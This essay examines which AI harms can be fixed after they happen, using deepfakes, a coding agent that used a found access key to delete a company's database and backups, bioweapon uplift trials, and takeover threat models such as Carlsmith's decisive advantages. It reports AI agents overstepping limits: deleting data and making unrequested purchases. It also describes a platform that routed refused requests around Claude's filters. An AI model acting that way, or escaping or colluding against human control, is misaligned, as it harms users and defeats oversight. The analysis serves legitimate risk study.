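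Sexual deepfakes, fabricated sexual images of real people, are harder to correct because the images keep doing damage after the developer has fixed the system. Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, these included about 23,000 images of children.

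X announced restrictions on January 14, 2026 (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*), roughly two weeks after the surge began. A day later, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the campaign group's sample were still on X.

The restrictions also worked badly. Nine reporters tested Grok after the announcement for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In some cases it still made sexualised images of people, even when the reporters had warned that those people did not consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the magazine WIRED found dozens of such images and videos on Grok's website months after the pledge.

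Even a perfect filter would not have removed the copies that people had already saved. People could also still have made such images with other generators, some of which run on private computers. Filters, takedown laws and prosecutions can reduce the number of future victims, but they cannot give existing victims control over where their images go.

### Cyberattacks, backups and the queue for repairs

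Whether an organisation recovers from a cyberattack depends heavily on where it keeps its backups. An accident in April 2026 showed the risk of keeping them in the wrong place. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found an access key on the user's computer and used it to delete the company's live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the same command also wiped the backups and that PocketOS was down for 30 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, the founder at first understood that Railway, which hosted the data, could recover neither the database nor the backups.

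Railway recovered the database. In the company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps a separate set of backups at another site in case of fires or hardware failures. A person who deleted the same data from Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route the agent used had no undo. Railway has now added the same delay to that route.

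An attacker would deliberately target the backups. In 2017 the NotPetya attack wiped computers across the shipping company Maersk and destroyed almost every copy of the records that controlled access to its network. By luck, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected the office there, and Maersk used it to rebuild in about ten days.

Recovery also depends on how many systems fail at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the fault had left many of the computers, like the Viking 1 lander, unable to receive a correction remotely. Technicians could still reach the computers, but had to repair them by hand over the following days.

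Suppose a specialist team needs five days to rebuild a hospital's network, and a country has 50 such teams. If attackers hit ten hospitals, all ten are working again in five days. If they hit 1,000, the last ones wait 100 days. The security hole, the patch and the backups are the same in both cases, but in the larger attack many patients go without proper care for months. This kind of repair backlog is the main reason to worry about AI in cyberattacks, because one model can search widely used software for flaws and many copies can attack at the same time.

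Backups can't undo data theft. If thieves steal a hospital's patient records, the hospital can restore them from a backup, but the thieves still have their copy.

### What nobody can recall

A developer can correct a fault for every user of a model it hosts, but not once the model's weights are public. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, someone had posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to take them down, but by then people around the world had copies. If the developer of such a model later releases a safer version, only the people who want it will install it. Users who have the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, usually for a small fraction of what it cost to build.

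Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. For most models this is tolerable, because society can absorb the misuse of a weak model, and outside researchers can study the weights and sometimes find problems the developer missed. Defences may also improve faster than an old model's usefulness to criminals. But a model may have abilities that nobody has discovered when its weights are published. If someone finds a year later that it can help with a serious attack, the developer can do little more than publish a warning.

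Methods are even harder to contain than weights, which are large files that need suitable hardware to run. A method may fit on a page or in someone's memory. Deleting OpenAI's long-running model, for example, would not have taken back the training technique it leaked on GitHub. The same would be true if a model revealed a way to make a disease more dangerous.

Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in late 2026. In a joint statement on December 5, they disclosed that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that these discoveries prompted a warning the US National Security Agency had recently issued. The companies told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They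 are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so no change to an AI model can remove them. Everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take several years in their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Keeping the methods secret gives other organisations time to do the same, but nobody knows how much. Two companies made the discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could as well, and others now know from the announcement that a search would succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI concede that laboratories outside America are also doing research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser,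 who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Replacing the cryptography protects only future messages. If the weaknesses allow decryption, an adversary who has recorded encrypted traffic could still read it. The companies' decision therefore makes most sense as prevention. They found the danger by testing models before release, and withheld the methods because publishing them would have been a mistake they could not correct.

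### Harms with no single failure to fix

People can report a deleted database or a stolen file. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that might never produce a specific incident to report. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over their own societies through many small changes, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott, but more because institutions need them. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and workers spend their wages on what companies sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems come to do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after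 people, and people will have less leverage over institutions. Something similar already happens in rentier states, which depend less on their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue.

Each step would make sense to whoever took it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster competitors, and a state that did so might fall behind its rivals. Every AI system involved could be doing what its owner had asked, leaving engineers no fault to patch. Some remedies would move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would be financially secure but depend on a state that no longer needed them.

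Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or irreversible decline. An accumulative risk is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe ends in collapse, whereas the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without one, in a growing economy.

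She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040, after years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment have worn away people's trust in institutions and in each other. AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and disinformation makes it hard to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A healthier society might have recovered from the same blackouts. Recovery thus depends partly on the condition of society before the harm occurs, and a developer who corrected each small disruption separately could miss their cumulative effect.

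Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local shock can become global, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Her scenario is a thought experiment that shows how such a collapse could happen but gives no estimate of its likelihood.

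Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both accounts leave out people's resistance. They include feedback that makes the trouble worse but none that holds it back, so their societies move towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička argues that in practice people who felt threatened by AI would organise, and events could branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they reply that opponents would be losing economic and political power while they tried, and that AI might help states predict and suppress protest. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early stages, when workers and voters still have the leverage that, in the theory, they later lose. Jedlička also expects major social conflict, so even a successful correction may not be peaceful.

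People can resist only what they notice, and some early evidence on whether they notice is discouraging. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. In some, people asked Claude to write romantic messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

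Users gave a thumbs-up to the moderate and severe cases more often than to conversations in general. A developer who relied on user ratings to find faults would count many of these cases as successes, which is close to the mistake OpenAI made with GPT-4o. Such cases also seemed to become more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may reflect a change in who was leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of single conversations on individuals, so their results do not show that whole societies are losing influence.

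A slow harm can still be reversible after it has gone a long way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Until the second condition holds, people can still reverse the loss. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions can no longer rebuild human expertise by normal means. Past that threshold, people might still know how to rebuild it, but doing so would take so much money and effort, for so long, that institutions would have no rational reason to choose it over relying on AI.

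Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, and they suggest ways to detect the drift. Governments could track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the growing complexity of laws, which is a rough guide to whether people can still understand them. Researchers do not yet know what levels should cause alarm, so a government could track all of these measures and still not know how long it had to act.

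## Biological attack: what could be corrected after the first one

How much people could correct after a biological attack depends mainly on whether the disease spreads from person to person. If it doesn't, the attack harms only the people the release reaches, and doctors can look for and treat them. If it does spread, the harm keeps growing long after the attacker has stopped. A third, more speculative kind of attack would use a disease severe enough to threaten civilisation.

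### Three grades of attack

The anthrax letters of 2001 belong to the first grade, because anthrax does not normally pass between people. On September 18, someone began mailing letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Between October 4 and November 20, doctors identified 22 cases, five of them fatal. According to the National Academies, 20 of those infected had handled mail or worked at sites that contaminated mail passed through. Nobody could connect the other two, who both died, with any of those sites. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics as a precaution.

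The outbreak lasted weeks, but the investigation took more than eight years. The FBI spent 600,000 hours on it and looked into more than 1,000 people. In 2008 its agents searched the home of Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist. He died by suicide soon afterwards, so no court tested the case against him. The Justice Department closed the investigation in February 2010. The FBI concluded that Ivins had acted alone, though Time (2013) noted that his role was still in dispute.

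The United States changed its defences before it had that answer. In 2002 Congress required laboratories that held the most dangerous agents to register and had the government vet the people who worked with them. The Postal Service put detectors in its sorting centres, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for vaccines and treatments. Some of this was hard to reconcile with the FBI's eventual conclusion, since more money for biodefence gave more people the kind of access Ivins had. Still, the country withstood the attack and made another one through the post harder. By the definitions used here, the harm was recoverable, although five people died. A much larger release of an agent that doesn't spread could kill enough people to be catastrophic, though the number of victims would still depend on how many people it reached.

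A contagious disease can spread beyond the people exposed in the attack. Suppose the attack infects one person, and each infected person infects two others. The tenth round of infections produces about 1,000 new cases and the twentieth about a million. If an AI developer learned after the tenth round that its model had helped the attacker, fixing the model that day would not prevent any cases in the eleventh.

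The COVID-19 pandemic, whose origin scientists still dispute, shows how little it can help to identify the virus behind an outbreak. Researchers published the virus's genome on January 11, 2020, just after Chinese officials reported the first death. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December, which was unusually fast. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, by the end of 2021. Nearly all of them came after researchers had published the genome, and the virus is still circulating.

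A deliberate pandemic of similar size to COVID-19 would not be final, because people could still improve their defences afterwards, as they could after COVID-19. But few people would accept 15 million deaths to find out that a chatbot needed a better filter, so the harm would be too great to rely on fixing the system afterwards. Better vaccines or cleaner indoor air would change that only if they kept the death toll far lower.

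Nielsen (2025) considers the third grade in *ASI existential risk*, asking whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to use and could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one or can prove that none exists. Nielsen points out that even a disease that killed half the population would expose the survivors to war and the failure of basic infrastructure. If they could still run laboratories and govern themselves, or regained those abilities, they could correct the cause, though after losses greater than any in recorded history. Otherwise, there would be no second attempt. Anyone else who still had the recipe would also remain a threat to the survivors.

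The critics' argument does not need this third grade, because an AI-assisted pandemic would be unaffordable even if humanity was certain to survive it.

### The attack nobody noticed

Fixing a system after milder failures works only if somebody recognises them. In the summer of 1993, the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to start an anthrax epidemic from the roof of its building in Kameido, Tokyo. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi et al., 2004) reconstructs what the neighbours and officials saw.

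On June 29, five residents complained about a foul smell. The next day there were 41 complaints. Officials asked to inspect the building, but the cult refused. On July 1 residents reported loud noises and a mist coming from the roof, and the complaints rose to 118. Officials photographed the mist and refrigerated samples of the fluid running down the wall. On July 2 the cult agreed to stop and move out. When officials entered the building two weeks later, the equipment was gone.

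According to Science News' *Cult Anthrax*, officials suspected that the cult had been disposing of bodies, so they had the fluid tested for human proteins. The test found none, and the inquiry stalled without anyone testing for anthrax. Police uncovered the cult's biological programme only after it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. In May 1996, the public learned what had happened in Kameido. Starting in late 1999, scientists tested the one remaining sample and found anthrax bacteria in it. In a survey that year, doctors at 39 local clinics and hospitals could recall no cases consistent with anthrax.

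Society could hardly hope for a better warning than this attack. It apparently infected nobody, it happened in the open, and officials had physical evidence within days. If officials had understood that evidence, police might have raided the cult well before the subway attack, but the sample sat in storage for six years. An AI-assisted attempt that failed more quietly, say in a rented room with no neighbours to complain, would leave even less to learn from.

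### Why a patch might come too late, or never

After the 2001 anthrax attacks, American officials could put detectors in mail sorting centres without knowing who had posted the letters. An AI developer has a harder job, because it can't correct what its model did until it knows that the model helped an attacker. It might never find out, because the attacker may have run the model on a private computer or used a service that stores no conversations. Even complete records might not show whether the model helped, because a weapon-maker and a vaccine researcher can ask the same questions about a disease.

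Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support either medicine or weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It notes that people in a weapons programme may not know its purpose. In the Soviet programme, thousands of scientists believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

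In one case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering a virus in potentially dangerous ways. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. In May 2026 it banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and warned governments and other AI companies.

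The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then set up more permissive models to answer the biology questions that Claude would refuse, and wrote a test that failed if any such question reached Claude by mistake. The virus research continued during this work, and Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had described the job as reducing unnecessary refusals.

Parts of this episode support fixing AI systems after they fail. Anthropic detected the activity before anyone was harmed, learned how the platform worked and used the findings to improve its safeguards. In another case, its filters confined a researcher to two weaker models, which Anthropic thinks gave limited help. But a patch to Claude doesn't change other models. If the platform's users can get an answer elsewhere, the patch may reduce Claude's part in a future attack without making the attack much less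 likely. A patch also can't take back information that a model has already given an attacker.

### Measuring help without waiting for an attack

To estimate how much AI would help an attacker, researchers therefore give volunteers safe tasks that need similar skills. They measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone. There was good reason to test this by early 2025, because OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. That result didn't establish whether a beginner using o3 could do laboratory work.

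Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

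Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the people with AI got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with an uncertainty range from a modest disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people with AI came to see it as less helpful over the eight weeks.

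So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

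Results are very different when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores for comparison. They did not get the most out of the AI models, which often did better alone. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

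AI supplies knowledge, but laboratory work also demands skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think this only partly reconciles the findings above. They examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step that needed no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as passing that step, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Bad advice from the models was often the reason the other 27 did not. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29 with a workable plan.

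The higher figure may overstate the participants' ability, because those who got the plan right were probably more capable anyway. But the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, which is that novices would have failed for lack of manual skill however good the advice was. The trial, the largest of its kind, also tested models that were out of date by the time it was published, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most.

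### Safeguards before the evidence was in

AI companies had to decide what to do before any of these results existed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections, which it reserves for models that might substantially help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but it could not confidently rule out the need, as it had for its previous model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists, among earlier studies, a small planning trial in which participants scored 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it.

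OpenAI made a similar decision that July with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies added safeguards because they could not show that their models were safe without them, which reversed the usual burden of proof. Anthropic's safeguards included filters that check requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls. Some of these controls limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights unnoticed.

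This precaution still included fixing filters after they failed. Anthropic expected people to find new ways around its filters, so it paid outsiders to look for them and planned to train new filters on whatever they found. This is sensible because a filter that fails when a paid tester attacks it harms nobody. It works less well if an attacker finds a gap first and tells no one.

By 2026, test results had become less reassuring. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several developers had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, and that it was still hard to judge how much practical barriers would hinder attackers. In September, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well short of being able to help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research, but that it could not say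 the same of its current models. It released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biology. It also concluded that filters alone cannot tell good purposes from bad ones in advanced research, and that the strongest biological abilities can be offered safely only to verified users.

OpenAI has moved towards testing what a model can do without a novice operating it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests from November in which the model predicted the results of unpublished experiments, devised new methods for computational biology, and ran a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

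Another approach is to compare a new model with those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether an early version of Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. The comparison is reasonable for a single release, since a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have does little harm, but it can mislead over many releases. If ten models in a row each give 10% more help than the one before, every developer can call its own contribution small, but the tenth gives about 2.6 times as much help as the model they started from.

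### The case for doubting AI-enabled bioweapons

Sceptics can cite Aum Shinrikyo as evidence. By the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with real scientific expertise, and it wanted to bring about the end of the world. It still failed to infect anyone in Kameido. A lone attacker with a chatbot would have far less money and help. Hong and colleagues gave their novices a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and eight weeks of paid time, and about 95% of those with AI still did not complete the core tasks. Real attackers would also have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory, join the steps into one process and avoid arrest. Few people have the skill to do all this, few want to, and hardly anyone has both the skill and the desire.

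Automation has not removed these barriers so far. Scientists in Shanghai built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people still had to build it, prepare and restock its supplies, and help when machines broke down. He thinks such laboratories will lower the skill their users need, but the AutoDNA experiments do not show that a novice could do anything dangerous with one.

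Nielsen worries about these risks, but thinks the best sceptical reply is that society doesn't depend on AI companies alone for protection. Governments can control laboratory equipment, suppliers can check orders for dangerous genetic sequences, and police can watch groups that talk about mass murder. People have handled thousands of new technologies by dealing with problems as they came up. Nielsen expects this to keep working for a while, but doubts that institutions can keep up if AI makes dangerous discoveries quickly.

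Biosecurity researchers also disagree about how high the practical barriers are. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so society should not count on inexperience to protect it. Trials with beginners also leave out experts in neighbouring fields. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these experts could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained scientist who lacks one specialty may be much closer to success than a novice.

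The sceptics question how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is. They give no reason to think that people could undo one, so the assessment of the second grade of attack does not change. Likelihood still matters to what developers should do, because strict safeguards block some legitimate medical research, and a company could reasonably accept blocking less of it if the attack were almost impossible.

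Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that if a future version of the novice trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. That estimate would follow if about a quarter of the risk came from people held back by a lack of laboratory skill and the rest, including accidents and state programmes, stayed the same. Nobody has yet published such a trial with the models of late 2026. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models, but a null result would be weak evidence about how much AI helps trained scientists, and it would start to go out of date with the next release.

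## Loss of control: whether there is a first attempt that must succeed

A complete loss of control over AI would differ from an AI-assisted pandemic because the system that needed correcting could stop people from correcting it. Some researchers conclude that developers will face a first attempt at alignment that has to succeed. Others agree but think developers can learn most of what they need before that attempt. The dispute concerns only the most extreme losses of control, and most losses of control seen so far have been brief.

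### Degrees of lost control

Official definitions of loss of control differ widely. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any case in which people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report covers only cases in which people have no clear path to regaining control. The Replit agent's deletion of a database during a code freeze arguably fits the European definition but not the report's.

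Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to sort these cases by degree in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 gave enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They rank events by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm it has already started). Interrupting a harm here means keeping it from spreading further, not reversing the damage already done.

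They distinguish three degrees:

- A deviation does limited harm, and people can contain it easily. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, once bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
- A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people manage it in the end. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People take the affected systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.
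- A strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded losses of control and four were strict. Deviations are recoverable, and only a strict loss of control is final. A bounded loss of control, like an engineered pandemic, may still be too harmful to accept even once.

This scheme works less well for a slow takeover. Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show an event that does little damage at first but lasts forever. They also left human disempowerment out of their review because it is so uncertain. If AI systems quietly gained permanent control of an economy, the damage in the first few years might be no greater than in a deviation, yet nobody could reverse the takeover. Stix and colleagues do acknowledge that people could lose control gradually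 and might be unable to say when it happened.

### The first critical try

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try". He meant the first time an AI system is intelligent enough that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. The system might reach that level without anyone releasing it, for example by breaking into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

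Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky accepted that developers could gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems first, but they could not learn from the fatal mistake. If, after every catastrophe, people could go back four years and try again, he wrote, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He also expected a highly intelligent system to have options that weaker ones lack. Some problems might therefore first appear at the dangerous level, or reappear there after developers had patched them in a weaker system.

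Paul Christiano, whose account of low-stakes alignment describes when repeated correction is enough, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agreed that alignment must work on the first critical try, but not that developers can learn nothing about it from earlier experiments and failures. He thought Yudkowsky often conflated these two claims. Developers can already study small-scale versions of alignment failures, for example, and try to understand how a model works internally.

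Christiano also doubted that AI capability would make one drastic leap. He argued that developers train systems continuously as their intelligence grows, so no method has to carry over from a very weak system to a very strong one in a single step. Yudkowsky had argued that once systems learn to hide their faults, developers will stop seeing the other problems in advance. Christiano replied that developers can study this deception before it becomes dangerous, and that if they solve it, they can see the remaining problems and work on them.

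Christiano's reply also concedes that companies might neglect alignment until it is too late, even if the necessary experiments were available all along. His reason is that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one. The institutional problem alone is serious for a strategy of fixing systems after they fail, because that strategy depends on companies doing the work that failures show to be necessary.

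### When having one try is alarming

Having only one try is not alarming in itself. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of someone who drinks from a bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker will never learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that this doesn't matter. The same is true of a small experiment near a supervolcano if, on existing evidence, it is very unlikely to set off an eruption. No existential risk allows a second attempt, so the lack of one doesn't show how likely a particular disaster is.

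People also sometimes succeed at very difficult things the first time, as they did with the Moon landing. They rehearse where failure does less harm, until they have good reason to expect success in the real setting. Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that this kind of rehearsal won't work, and he points out that this claim is separate and needs its own argument.

He also distinguishes uncertainty about a danger from the difficulty of avoiding it. Scientists might think the volcano experiment had a 10% chance of causing a disaster when in fact no version of it could cause an eruption. They would then survive however carelessly they worked. Similarly, ordinary training might never produce an AI system that pretends to be aligned in order to gain power later. Developers would then pass the test without having solved anything, but they would have taken a terrible gamble if they didn't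 know beforehand that training wouldn't produce such a system.

In Carlsmith's account, the critical try comes when an AI system, or a set of them, first has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower humanity if it tried. Before that point, people are safe because AI systems can't take over, but afterwards their safety depends on the systems choosing not to. Developers might not notice the change, since each new system might have only a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last. Avoiding a takeover once would also not be enough, because the next system could have the same advantage.

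Carlsmith adds that developers make a critical try when they rely on a system's weakness. If a safety case depends on the claim that a model could not escape even if it tried, and the claim is wrong, the developers may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

An AI system has what Carlsmith calls a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. He counts copies of a model as one agent if they work towards the same goals, even if they run on a very large number of computers. People could prevent such an advantage by spreading power widely and continually improving defences, so that the rest of the world could resist any one system. Prevention would be much harder if one system could copy and improve itself very quickly. Once a system had the advantage, its decision to take over would be enough to cause a disaster that people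 would have no chance to correct.

A set of AI systems has a coordination advantage if its members could take over if they managed to coordinate. This is harder to avoid, because the obvious protection against a powerful AI is another powerful AI. A company might need one superintelligent system to defend its network against a superintelligent hacker, and another to check work that its staff can't understand. Each added system makes it harder for any one system to take over alone, but increases what they could all do together.

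People could rely more on tools that don't pursue goals of their own and cut off the channels AI systems would use to conspire. Carlsmith thinks this may work with systems only somewhat more capable than people, but would be difficult with much more capable ones. If AI development continues unabated, he thinks some set of systems will probably gain this kind of advantage. Disaster would require every system essential to the plan to join in, so people might have a chance to intervene if one refused.

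AI systems might also disempower people without agreeing to act together. They have a short-term correlation advantage if humanity could not recover from many of them seeking power within a short period, even in competition with each other. They are very unlikely to all do so at the same moment by chance, but a war or natural disaster could give many of them a better opportunity at once. One system's visible attempt could also prompt others to act, perhaps because they wanted a share of the gains or feared that people would tighten control if the attempt failed. Preventing communication would not stop this, so Carlsmith considers a correlation advantage even harder to avoid than a coordination advantage. People might be able to correct any one of these systems but not have time to correct them all, just as there would be too few repair teams if attackers hit 1,000 hospitals instead of ten.

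A long-term correlation advantage is the same danger spread over a longer period. Suppose one system escapes from its developer and another escapes six months later. If people have regained full control of the first by then, it doesn't add to the danger from the second. This kind of advantage is therefore easier to avoid and leaves the most room for fixing systems after they fail, as long as people notice each escape and deal with it fully. If they don't, even loosely related failures can accumulate over the longer period.

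The likelihood of a first critical try therefore depends on which kind of advantage AI systems gain. Carlsmith thinks society can and should try to ensure that no single system is ever able to take over. He is less hopeful about groups of systems, and he doesn't estimate how hard it would be to give them safe motives.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that abstract reasoning about future AI agents is nearly worthless. The reader argued that if people had been told decades ago that everyone would rely on an AI agent in their phone, they might have feared a takeover, yet nobody worries that Siri will conspire to give everyone wrong directions. This is a good reason to distrust detailed predictions, but a weaker objection to his categories, which describe what would follow if systems had abilities that Siri lacks. Another reader thought people might lose control before any AI had a decisive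 advantage, by failing to stop a process that was going badly while they still could.

Stix and colleagues describe a similar "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. They expect society to reach this state eventually unless it manages the pressures to adopt AI much more carefully. They think an ordinary malfunction could then be the trigger, even if researchers had solved alignment. On this view, succeeding at one critical try would not be enough, because people would have to keep preventing a loss of control for as long as the vulnerability lasted.

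### The Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on May 4, 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In it, he also used the loss of the Viking 1 lander to argue that a project can get only one chance even when engineers have learned a great deal beforehand.

NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992, at a cost of $813 million. It lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best explanation is that a valve leaked fuel and oxidiser vapours, which built up in the probe's pipes during 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted.

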